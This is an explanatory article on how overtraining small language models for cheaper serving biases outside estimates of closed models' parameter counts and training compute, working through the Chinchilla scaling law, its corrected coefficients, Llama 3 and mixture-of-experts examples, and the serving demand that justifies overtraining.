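# How overtraining for cheap serving distorts estimates of the size and training compute of closed AI models

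## Model size, training data and the compute-optimal rule

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Three numbers describe its scale: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens of text it trained on (D), and the amount of arithmetic used in training (C). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and some developers also publish D. A closed model is available only as a service. Customers can see its outputs, price and speed, but the company does not disclose N, D or C.

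Companies have become more secretive about these numbers. Stanford HAI's AI Index chapter *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators. Six developers, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on the group of indicators that covers model size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and that training data and training compute are among the most opaque subjects.

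Outsiders often estimate a closed model's size and training compute by working back from its abilities through a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to model size (N) and training data (D). A single formula cannot be solved for two unknowns, so the estimator has to assume something about how the developer divided compute between size and data. It is convenient to assume the developer chose the division that makes training most efficient, but developers who expect heavy use have a good reason to choose a different one.

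### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into, typically words or parts of words. The number of training tokens, D, includes repeats, so two passes over a trillion-token collection count as two trillion training tokens.

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

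Training compute follows almost mechanically from N and D. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a research organisation's database of AI models, sets out the arithmetic. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

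C ≈ 6 × N × D

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The approximation is good. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed operation count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximation.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them, so their total parameters far outnumber their active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Only active parameters belong in the compute formula. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. That gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would give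 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high. The model has about 21 training tokens per total parameter and about 670 per active parameter, so a tokens-per-parameter figure for this kind of model is close to useless unless it is labelled as total or active.

### Why a fixed budget has a best split

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles a model's size can train it on only half as many tokens, because C is proportional to N times D. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, with up to about 16 billion parameters, to find the best point on this trade-off.

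One experiment in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. It trained a group of models of many sizes at each budget, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run in the group used the same compute. Within each group, final loss fell as model size increased, then rose. Models below the size with the lowest loss were too small to make use of all their training text, and models above it had seen too little text.

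They also fitted a formula to all their results, now usually known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model of any size could get below because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as the training data grows. The reducible loss is the sum of these two penalties.

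The valley falls straight out of this. A developer can spend one per cent more compute on a slightly larger model or on slightly more text. If one of those purchases lowers the loss more than the other, the split is wrong and the developer should shift compute towards the better purchase. The best split is the point at which both buy the same improvement:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so N and D should grow roughly in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The ratio of D to N came out at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the 20-to-1 rule.

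The rule overturned the advice of an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, who had estimated the exponent for N at 0.73. This implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) say much of the disagreement arose because the older study left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, and used small models, where those parameters are a large share of the total.

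DeepMind's earlier model Gopher fitted the older pattern, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, well above Gopher's 60.0%, and was much cheaper to run. The researchers note that this is only one comparison at large scale.

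### The corrected coefficients

The formula's coefficients, as published in the 2022 paper, imply an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the paper's other two methods and the recipe for Chinchilla itself. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original data were not public, so the Epoch AI team recovered 240 runs from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

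| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Two mistakes explain the difference. The body of the 2022 paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More importantly, the original team's fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit, because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

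The corrected law is consistent with the 20-to-1 rule. At Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, it puts the optimum at 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model that DeepMind built. The law predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, with size and data penalties of 0.08 each. By the same law, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its size penalty is smaller, at 0.05, but its data penalty is 0.13.

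The large standard error on B is less serious than it looks, because B and β compensate for each other and quite different pairs give nearly the same curve over the range of the data. Shape of Code's blog post *chinchilla scaling a replication using the pdf* (2024) found that the Epoch team had made a small mistake in reading the plot's size axis. Correcting it raises A by about 7%, well within the stated error. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper disagree with its own architectural details by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law with each version of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time.

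The optimal ratio is less certain when extrapolated to larger training budgets. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit. The optimum also depends on the training text, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports optima of around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer web datasets. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore best treated as a convention with some supporting evidence.

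### Overtraining

The 20-to-1 rule answers a narrow question. It minimises loss for a fixed training budget and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, for nothing else. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, define overtraining as training a model on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. The overtraining factor, k, expresses the excess as a multiple:

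k = (D/N) / 20

One of their models had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, about 640 per parameter, so k is 32. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, k is about 34 if N means active parameters and about 1 if it means total parameters. The 2022 experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is active, so they don't show which comparison is better. The value k = 1 is also only an approximate optimum, because 20 tokens per parameter would be nearly twice the best ratio on the newer web datasets. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure and includes a similar warning about it.

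Developers accept overtraining because they pay for training once but pay to serve every token, and the cost per token rises with N. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a smaller model trained for longer is therefore usually cheaper to deploy.

Overtraining is different from overfitting, despite the similar name. An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of its training text so closely that it gets worse on new text, typically after too many passes over the same material. An overtrained model is better than the same model would have been with less training, though worse than the larger model that could have been trained with the same compute. In the Chinchilla law, the data penalty falls with every additional token, and the runs used to fit the law never completed a full pass over their dataset.

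### Why one score cannot reveal size or data

An outsider cannot determine a closed model's size from its loss alone, even in the most favourable case, where a test score gives the loss exactly and the developer's training methods match those behind the Chinchilla law. A loss of 1.97, for example, fits Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, but it also fits a model with 35 billion parameters and about 3.6 trillion tokens, or one with 140 billion parameters and 0.8 trillion tokens.

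Statisticians would call D a confounder here, a hidden variable that also affects the outcome, so neither N nor D can be inferred from the outcome alone. The 20-to-1 rule supplies the missing second equation, D = 20N, but that equation is wrong for an overtrained model. If the closed model is really the overtrained one with 35 billion parameters, the rule makes it look about twice its true size. The error in compute is much smaller because the overestimate of N and the underestimate of D partly cancel.

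Researchers who fit scaling laws run into the same trouble even when they know N and D for every run. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, consider what happens if every model in a study has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, r. With α and β equal, the law collapses to

L = E + (A + B/r^α) / N^α

The data then fix only the sum in the brackets. Countless combinations of A and B fit equally well but give different predictions for a model with a different ratio. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits based on more varied combinations of N and D predicted held-out results better in 97.3% of comparisons. Anyone who calibrates an estimate on compute-optimal models and applies it to an overtrained one risks the same error.

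The Chinchilla runs were more varied. By Kricheli and colleagues' tally, they ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, which is enough variety to pass their test. The corrected law can therefore predict the loss for combinations of N and D far from the optimum, which the 20-to-1 rule alone cannot do. Above 341 tokens per parameter, its predictions are extrapolations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on twice that many tokens per active parameter.

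## How far the compute-optimal assumption leads estimates astray

Overtraining distorts all of the following estimates, but by very different amounts depending on what the outsider already knows. Someone who knows a model's size can use the 20-to-1 rule to estimate its training compute. Someone who knows the compute, perhaps from news about a data centre, can use the same rule to estimate the size. Someone who knows only how well the model performs can find the compute-optimal model that would perform equally well, and use its size and compute as estimates.

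Meta's Llama 3 models make a good test because the true numbers are public and the models are dense. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used about 15 trillion training tokens and deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal. The model with 8 billion parameters (8B) has 1,875 tokens per parameter, so k is about 94. The 70B model has 214, so k is about 10.7. The largest model serves as a control because Meta chose its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens after its own scaling experiments suggested that this was close to compute-optimal. It has 39 tokens per parameter, so k is 1.9.

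### From size to compute

By the definition of k, an overtrained model has D = 20kN. Its true training compute is therefore

C = 6 × N × 20kN = 120kN²

An outsider who assumes compute-optimal training (k = 1) estimates training compute at 120N², which is too low by a factor of k. For Llama 3 8B, this gives 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the actual figure is 7.2 × 10²³, higher by a factor of 94. That error is well outside the range Epoch AI allows for even the least certain estimates in its database, which it grades "speculative" and gives a 90% range of a factor of 31 either way.

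Estimators still infer training tokens from model size. Alan D. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who publishes figures for hundreds of models, starts each token estimate from the model's size and an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts it using what the developer has said about compute, training time, hardware and data. The estimate has to depend mostly on the adjustment, because no single ratio comes close to fitting current models. The highest ratio in a list that Thompson (2023) has kept up to date belongs to LFM2.5-350M, which Liquid AI released in April 2026. It has 350 million parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. The 20-to-1 rule would understate its compute by a factor of 4,000.

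### From compute to size

For a model trained with compute C, the compute-optimal assumption gives an estimated size of √(C/120) parameters. If the model's true size is N, its compute is 120kN², so the estimate is √k × N, which is too high by a factor of √k. The estimated number of training tokens is too low by the same factor.

| Model | k | True compute (FLOP) | Compute inferred from size | Size inferred from compute |
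|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ (94× too low) | 77B (9.7× too high) |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.7 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²³ (10.7× too low) | 229B (3.3× too high) |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.9 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ (1.9× too low) | 562B (1.4× too high) |

The square root makes this calculation less sensitive to errors, including errors in the compute figure itself. If the outsider's compute figure is three times too high, the size estimate rises by a factor of only 1.7.

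The rule used to work quite well. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers tried to minimise training compute for a given level of ability from 2020 to March 2023, but this changed when demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Meta's 70B models fall on either side of the change. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter, and the rule would put its size at 84 billion parameters, only 20% too high. For Llama 3 70B, the rule gives 229 billion. Anyone who applied it to both would conclude that Meta had nearly tripled the model's size between generations, but Meta had kept the size the same and used the extra compute to train on more data.

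Replacing the assumed optimum of 20 tokens per parameter with a higher one reduces the error a little, but most of the error comes from Meta's decision to train past the optimum. Meta's own scaling experiments point to a higher optimum than 20. Extrapolated to the 405B model's budget, they suggest 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that the optimal number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53. Working back from the 402B point with that exponent gives an optimum of about 59 billion parameters for Llama 3 8B's compute budget and about 165 billion for Llama 3 70B's. These estimates are still more than seven times and more than twice the models' actual sizes, respectively.

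### Which parameters to count in a mixture-of-experts model

With a mixture-of-experts model, the outsider also has to decide whether to measure size by total or active parameters. The developer's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI lists the model at 400 tokens per active parameter and 22 per total parameter, so k, the ratio to the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, is 20 using active parameters and 1.1 using total parameters.

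DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-to-size formula turns this into 165 billion parameters, which is 4.5 times the active count and a quarter of the total count. An outsider relying on this figure would overestimate the cost of serving, which depends mostly on active parameters, and underestimate how much memory the model takes up.

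Estimating compute from size is even more error-prone. If the outsider puts DeepSeek-V3's active parameter count into 120N², the result is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 20 times too low. The total parameter count gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 16 times too high, even though the model was trained on about 20 tokens per total parameter. This happens because 120N² uses N both to guess the number of tokens and to count the operations per token, and only active parameters should be used to count operations.

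An outsider who knows both the total and active parameter counts could assume 20 training tokens per total parameter, then count six operations per active parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 10% too low. That accuracy is at least partly luck, because the ratio of tokens to total parameters varies between models. In Epoch AI's table, the ratio is 15.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, so the method would also work fairly well there, but it is 91 for Databricks's DBRX, whose compute the method would underestimate by a factor of 4.5.

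### From capability to both

An outsider with no confirmed figures has to start from the model's performance. In the favourable case assumed earlier, test results reveal the model's loss exactly. Many combinations of N and D give that loss, and the compute-optimal assumption selects the one at which a little more compute would lower the loss equally whether the developer used it to enlarge the model or to train on more data.

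Under this condition, with the corrected coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues published, the size penalty is 51% of the reducible loss and the data penalty is 49%. So the outsider subtracts E from the loss, splits the remainder 51 to 49, and solves the size penalty for N and the data penalty for D.

For Llama 3 8B, the scaling law gives a size penalty of 0.173 and a data penalty of 0.032. They add up to a reducible loss of 0.205, 85% of which comes from the model's small size. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would split it almost evenly, into penalties of 0.105 and 0.100. That model would have 34 billion parameters and be trained on 0.64 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming that Llama 3 8B was compute-optimal would therefore overestimate its size by a factor of 4.2 and underestimate its training compute by a factor of 5.5.

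Llama 3 70B has the same data penalty and a size penalty of 0.081. The compute-optimal model with the same loss has 186 billion parameters and is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming compute-optimal training therefore makes the size estimate 2.7 times too high, but the compute estimate only 1.7 times too low. For the 405B control, the size estimate is 1.5 times too high and the compute estimate is within 7% of the true value.

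At moderate overtraining, then, capability misleads much more about size than about compute. The two errors are tied together by simple algebra:

(size error)² × compute error = tokens per parameter ÷ the optimal ratio

For the 70B model, the law's optimum is about 17.6 tokens per parameter, so the right-hand side is 12.2, which is close to 2.7 squared times 1.7. As overtraining increases, the compute error accounts for a larger share of it. By the corrected law, the two errors are equal, at 3.8 each, when the model has 56 times the optimal ratio, a little over 1,000 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B is beyond that point, so its compute estimate is further off than its size estimate.

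A more accurate compute figure can make the size estimate worse. If the outsider learns the true compute of Llama 3 8B and then applies the 20-to-1 rule, the size estimate rises from 34 billion to 77 billion parameters. The earlier underestimate of compute had offset part of the error in the assumed ratio.

None of these figures is very precise. If the outsider underestimates the 70B model's loss by 0.01, the compute estimate rises by about 70% and the size estimate by about 30%. That error changes the compute estimate as much as all of the model's overtraining does.

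The estimates also depend on the coefficients. With the original, unrounded 2022 values, the same calculation gives 29 billion parameters and 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, and 115 billion parameters and 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3 70B. The errors look smaller because those coefficients set the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters too high, which makes the Llama models seem less overtrained. Calculations published before the 2024 correction tend to have this flaw.

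### The curve of equal loss

All the combinations of N and D that produce a given loss form a curve, and the compute-optimal model is the cheapest point on it. This is how Hoffmann and colleagues drew their efficient frontier in the original paper. The corrected law gives these points for the loss of Llama 3 8B, which it puts at 2.02:

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (C, in FLOP) |
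|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |
| 6 billion | 158 trillion | 26,000 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 billion (Llama 3 8B) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 12 billion | 3.4 trillion | 283 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 16 billion | 1.8 trillion | 112 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 34 billion (compute-optimal) | 0.64 trillion | 19 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 0.36 trillion | 5 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 200 billion | 0.22 trillion | 1 | 2.6 × 10²³ |

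Size is so hard to infer because a developer can vary it widely without changing compute much. In the middle of the table, between 16 and 70 billion parameters, size varies by a factor of more than four while compute changes by about a third.

A compute-optimal model reaches a given capability with the least training compute, so the compute inferred from capability is a lower bound on the true figure, provided that the scaling law describes the developer's methods. The inferred size is not a bound, because it is too high for overtrained models and too low for undertrained ones. For Gopher, which was undertrained, the same method would give 47 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and about half the true compute.

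At the top of the table, the curve approaches a minimum model size. More data does not reduce the loss penalty due to a model's size, so once that penalty alone equals the reducible loss, no amount of data is enough to reach the same loss. The minimum is 4.9 billion parameters for the loss of Llama 3 8B and 27 billion for that of Llama 3 70B. Harm de Vries showed in *Go smol or go home* (2023) that the trade-off has the same shape at every budget, with size measured as a fraction of the compute-optimal size. The minimum is therefore always the same fraction, (β/(α+β))^(1/α), which is 15% with the corrected coefficients and 10% with the original ones.

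If no model can be smaller than 15% of the compute-optimal model with the same loss, overtraining alone can't make a model look more than about 6.8 times its true size, but the error in compute has no limit. For LFM2.5-350M, trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter, the law would give a size about 6 times too high and a compute figure about 100 times too low. These figures, however, extrapolate the law far beyond its evidence. Even Llama 3 8B has more than five times the highest ratio of tokens to parameters in the runs used to fit the law, and de Vries had already warned that nobody had fitted it to small models with very long training.

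De Vries also proposed a softer limit, the "critical model size", below which further shrinking stops being worthwhile. Using the original coefficients, de Vries put this at around 30% of the optimal size and found that a model half the optimal size needs 20% more compute, while one a quarter of the optimal size needs 188% more. The blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the corrected coefficients, and these figures rose to 26% and 360%.

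The same blog post's estimate for Llama 3 70B rests on a misreading of its own table. The post gives the equivalent compute-optimal model as about 260 billion parameters, while the calculation above gives 186 billion. Llama 3 70B has about ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and the post's estimate comes from looking up that factor of 10 in the column of token requirements. But that column gives total tokens as a multiple of the larger compute-optimal model's total. A model with 40% of the parameters and 4 times the tokens has 10 times the tokens per parameter, and the row for that model gives about 175 billion. By the corrected law, a 70B model would need nearly 60 trillion tokens to match a compute-optimal model of 260 billion parameters.

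### The difference in overtraining

The reference models in these calculations don't have to be compute-optimal. An outsider could remove the bias by comparing the closed model with open-weight models that have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters.

The reason is clearest in a version of the scaling law from Gadre and colleagues, who rewrote it in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N. If α and β are equal, the law becomes

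L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. For models that share one value of M, the bracket is a fixed number, and the reducible loss falls along a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Changing M moves the line up or down but leaves its slope alone. Gadre and colleagues saw such parallel lines in small models with between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter. An outsider who reads the compute of a closed model off a line with the wrong M is off by the gap between the two lines, and if the values of M match there is no gap.

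The simpler formulas change in the same way. If the reference models have M₁ tokens per parameter and the closed model has M₂, then compute inferred from size is too low by a factor of M₂/M₁, and size inferred from compute is too high by a factor of the square root of M₂/M₁. The errors depend on how overtrained the closed model is relative to the reference models. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter appears only because so many comparisons start from compute-optimal models.

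The corrected law can show how this works for inferences from capability. Each row below assumes a different set of reference models, all with the same number of tokens per parameter:

| Tokens per parameter of the reference models | Estimate for Llama 3 8B | Estimate for Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal (18 to 19) | 34B, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 186B, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 214 | 13B, 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 70B, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (correct) |
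| 1,875 | 8B, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP (correct) | 44B, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Calibrating on moderately overtrained reference models removes most of the size error for Llama 3 8B, but the compute estimate is still 3.3 times too low. If an outsider calibrates on heavily overtrained small models and then estimates a larger, less overtrained one, both errors change sign (bottom right-hand cell). Llama 3 70B would look like a 44B model trained with 3.4 times its real compute. An outsider who overcorrects for overtraining can therefore do about as badly as one who ignores it.

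M₂, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, is unknown for a closed model, so choosing reference models means guessing it. But a guess based on models that developers built for similar use at around the same time is likely to be closer to the true ratio than the compute-optimal value of 20.

Matching the ratio removes only the bias that comes from overtraining. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B scored 69.4% on MMLU in Meta's tests, slightly more than Chinchilla's 67.6%, although by the corrected law Chinchilla should have the lower loss. An outsider who used Chinchilla as the yardstick would give the Meta model an effective size of at least 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times its actual size. Overtraining alone could inflate the estimate by a factor of at most 6.8. Better data and post-training probably account for much of the remaining gap, and Meta reports using its 405B model to improve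 the smaller ones at that stage. For estimates from benchmark scores, Epoch AI therefore advises comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning models that get similar performance from the same compute.

The scaling law also has to match the model's architecture. To apply a dense-model law to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, an outsider has to set N to either the active or the total parameter count, and the law provides no basis for choosing. The compute-optimal dense model with the same loss has 116 billion parameters if N is the active count and 776 billion if N is the total.

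## How much overtraining the cost of serving should produce

An outsider can start estimating a closed model's ratio of training tokens to parameters from the developer's costs. Developers overtrain to make serving cheaper, so the traffic they expect should determine how far past the compute-optimal ratio it is economical to train. The theory gives a definite ratio once the traffic and the price of serving are known, but small changes in either can change that ratio greatly.

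### The cheapest model over its lifetime

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fix the loss, as a stand-in for the quality the developer wants, and look for the model that reaches it with the least compute for training and serving combined. The original compute-optimal problem instead fixes the training compute and looks for the lowest loss.

Serving a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of the cost of training on one, because there is no backward pass. If D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users, counting both prompts and answers, the total to minimise is

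6ND + 2N × D_inf

Suppose the developer makes the model 1% smaller and adds enough training text to keep the loss the same. Call the extra text q per cent. In the Chinchilla law, q is the size penalty times α, divided by the data penalty times β. Training compute then rises by about (q − 1) per cent, and serving compute falls by 1%. Shrinking the model pays until the two changes cancel out:

(q − 1) × 6ND = 2N × D_inf

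Writing q out in full gives the condition for the cheapest model:

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

With no users, the bracketed term equals 1 and the condition reduces to the compute-optimal one. More traffic raises that term, so the best choice is a smaller model trained on more data. Sardana and colleagues prove that no general formula gives N and D directly for a chosen loss and demand, so they solve for both numerically.

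The bracket is also the model's lifetime compute divided by its training compute. At a given training budget, the best number of tokens per parameter is the compute-optimal number multiplied by the bracket raised to the power 2/(α+β). This exponent is about 2.8 with the corrected coefficients.

| Tokens per parameter, as a multiple of the optimum | Training's share of lifetime compute | Tokens served per training token |
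|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 56% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 44% | 3.8 |
| 30 | 30% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 19% | 12.5 |

Suppose Chinchilla had to serve 10 trillion tokens. By the corrected law, a model half its size, trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, would perform as well and use 26% less compute for training and serving combined. Training the smaller model takes 30% more compute, but the compute it saves in serving offsets this after about 2.5 trillion served tokens.

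### From compute to money

Sardana and colleagues used the original Chinchilla coefficients, so the baseline models in the cases below already have 39 to 61 tokens per parameter. The savings are relative to those baselines.

| Baseline model | Tokens served | Least total compute | Least total money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.28T tokens | 0.2T | 5.4B, 0.37T tokens (saves 2.6%) | 2.9B, 0.93T tokens (saves 34%) |
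| 13B, 0.58T tokens | 1T | 8.3B, 0.97T tokens (saves 8.5%) | 4.3B, 3.1T tokens (saves 49%) |
| 30B, 1.56T tokens | 5T | 16.4B, 3.3T tokens (saves 16%) | 8.6B, 12.1T tokens (saves 58%) |
| 70B, 4.26T tokens | 10T | 41.6B, 7.9T tokens (saves 12%) | 21.5B, 27T tokens (saves 54%) |

The money column differs so much because a FLOP spent on generating text can cost far more than one spent on training. Chips process many tokens at once during training and when processing a prompt. They generate an answer one token at a time, and are idle for much of that time while data loads from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed on training and prompts but only 1% on output. Using cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic for serving offsets part of the extra cost.

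Let w be the cost of a serving FLOP relative to a training FLOP. The bracket then becomes 1 + w × D_inf/(3D). The assumptions in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* put w at about 12 to 14, averaged over prompts and answers. This explains why, for a 30B-quality model, minimizing cost gives about 1,400 tokens per parameter and minimizing compute gives only 200. *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, by Sardana, Portes and Doubov, gives another example, a 70B model that serves 2 trillion tokens. It uses only 1% more compute than the alternative that uses the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

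### The demand that would justify Llama 3

The condition also works backwards. For a model whose size and training tokens are public, it gives the traffic at which that model would have been the cheapest way to reach its quality:

D_inf = 3D × (q − 1)

Under the corrected law, q is 5.2 for Llama 3 8B, which means that making the model 1% smaller would take 5.2% more training text. With 15 trillion training tokens, that implies about 190 trillion tokens served. For Llama 3 70B, q is 2.45, which implies about 65 trillion tokens served.

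These figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or three. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* has coefficients that give 88 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 19 trillion for the 70B. The baseline also matters, because the same calculation implies 16 trillion tokens of demand for Llama 3 405B, whose size Meta chose for training efficiency. Meta's own experiments imply an optimum of roughly 35 to 39 tokens per parameter at the smaller models' budgets. Using that optimum as the baseline lowers the estimates to about 140 trillion for the 8B model and 38 trillion for the 70B. If each serving FLOP cost 12.5 times as much as a training FLOP, the original estimates of 190 trillion and 65 trillion would fall to 15 trillion and 5 trillion.

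Popular closed models reach this kind of traffic quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). By 4 December, the model had processed 100 trillion tokens for customers of its API, the interface through which other software uses it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That is about 70 million tokens a second. At this rate, the model would reach the demand that justifies Llama 3 8B in a month and the demand that justifies the 70B in ten days.

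A larger model needs proportionally more traffic to justify the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. On compute alone, hundredfold overtraining requires about 12.5 served tokens for each training token, or roughly 25,000 per parameter. That is 200 trillion served tokens for an 8B model, but more than 2,500 trillion for a model with 100 billion parameters. Developers should therefore overtrain their small models much more than their large ones unless the large ones attract far more use.

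Meta's models also show a limit to inferring serving demand from how heavily a model is overtrained. Their weights are open, so other companies and private users pay for much of the serving. Meta may have wanted models that were cheap for those users to run, or that fit on their hardware, regardless of its own serving costs.

### Many attempts at the same question

Sardana and colleagues assume that two models of equal quality get the same requests and answer each one once. But developers can also spend compute on several attempts at one question, and a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money.

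Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, build this into what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They set one budget for training, C = 6ND, and a separate one, C_inf, for serving. With m attempts (their paper uses k), serving takes 2N × m FLOP per token position, so

m = C_inf/(2N)

A serving budget of 140 billion FLOP allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model, ten by a 7B model, or seventy by a 1B model.

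Their first version of the law measures loss on a task and adds a third penalty, for having a finite number of attempts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/m^γ

G and γ are fitted constants. With a fixed serving budget, the new penalty grows with model size, because a larger model gets fewer attempts. Setting the derivative to zero at a fixed training budget gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/m^γ

The extra term on the right has the same effect as the bracket in the earlier condition: it shifts the balance towards a smaller model trained on more data. The total number of users does not enter the calculation, so heavy overtraining could make sense even for a model meant for a few difficult research problems, if the developer plans to sample from it hundreds of times per problem.

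The second version predicts accuracy, the chance that at least one of the m attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Applying this formula to an average p would overestimate accuracy, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the other half, ten attempts leave its score at 50%, but the formula with p = 0.5 predicts 99.9%. Roberts and colleagues avoid this by fitting a distribution of success rates that shifts with N and D.

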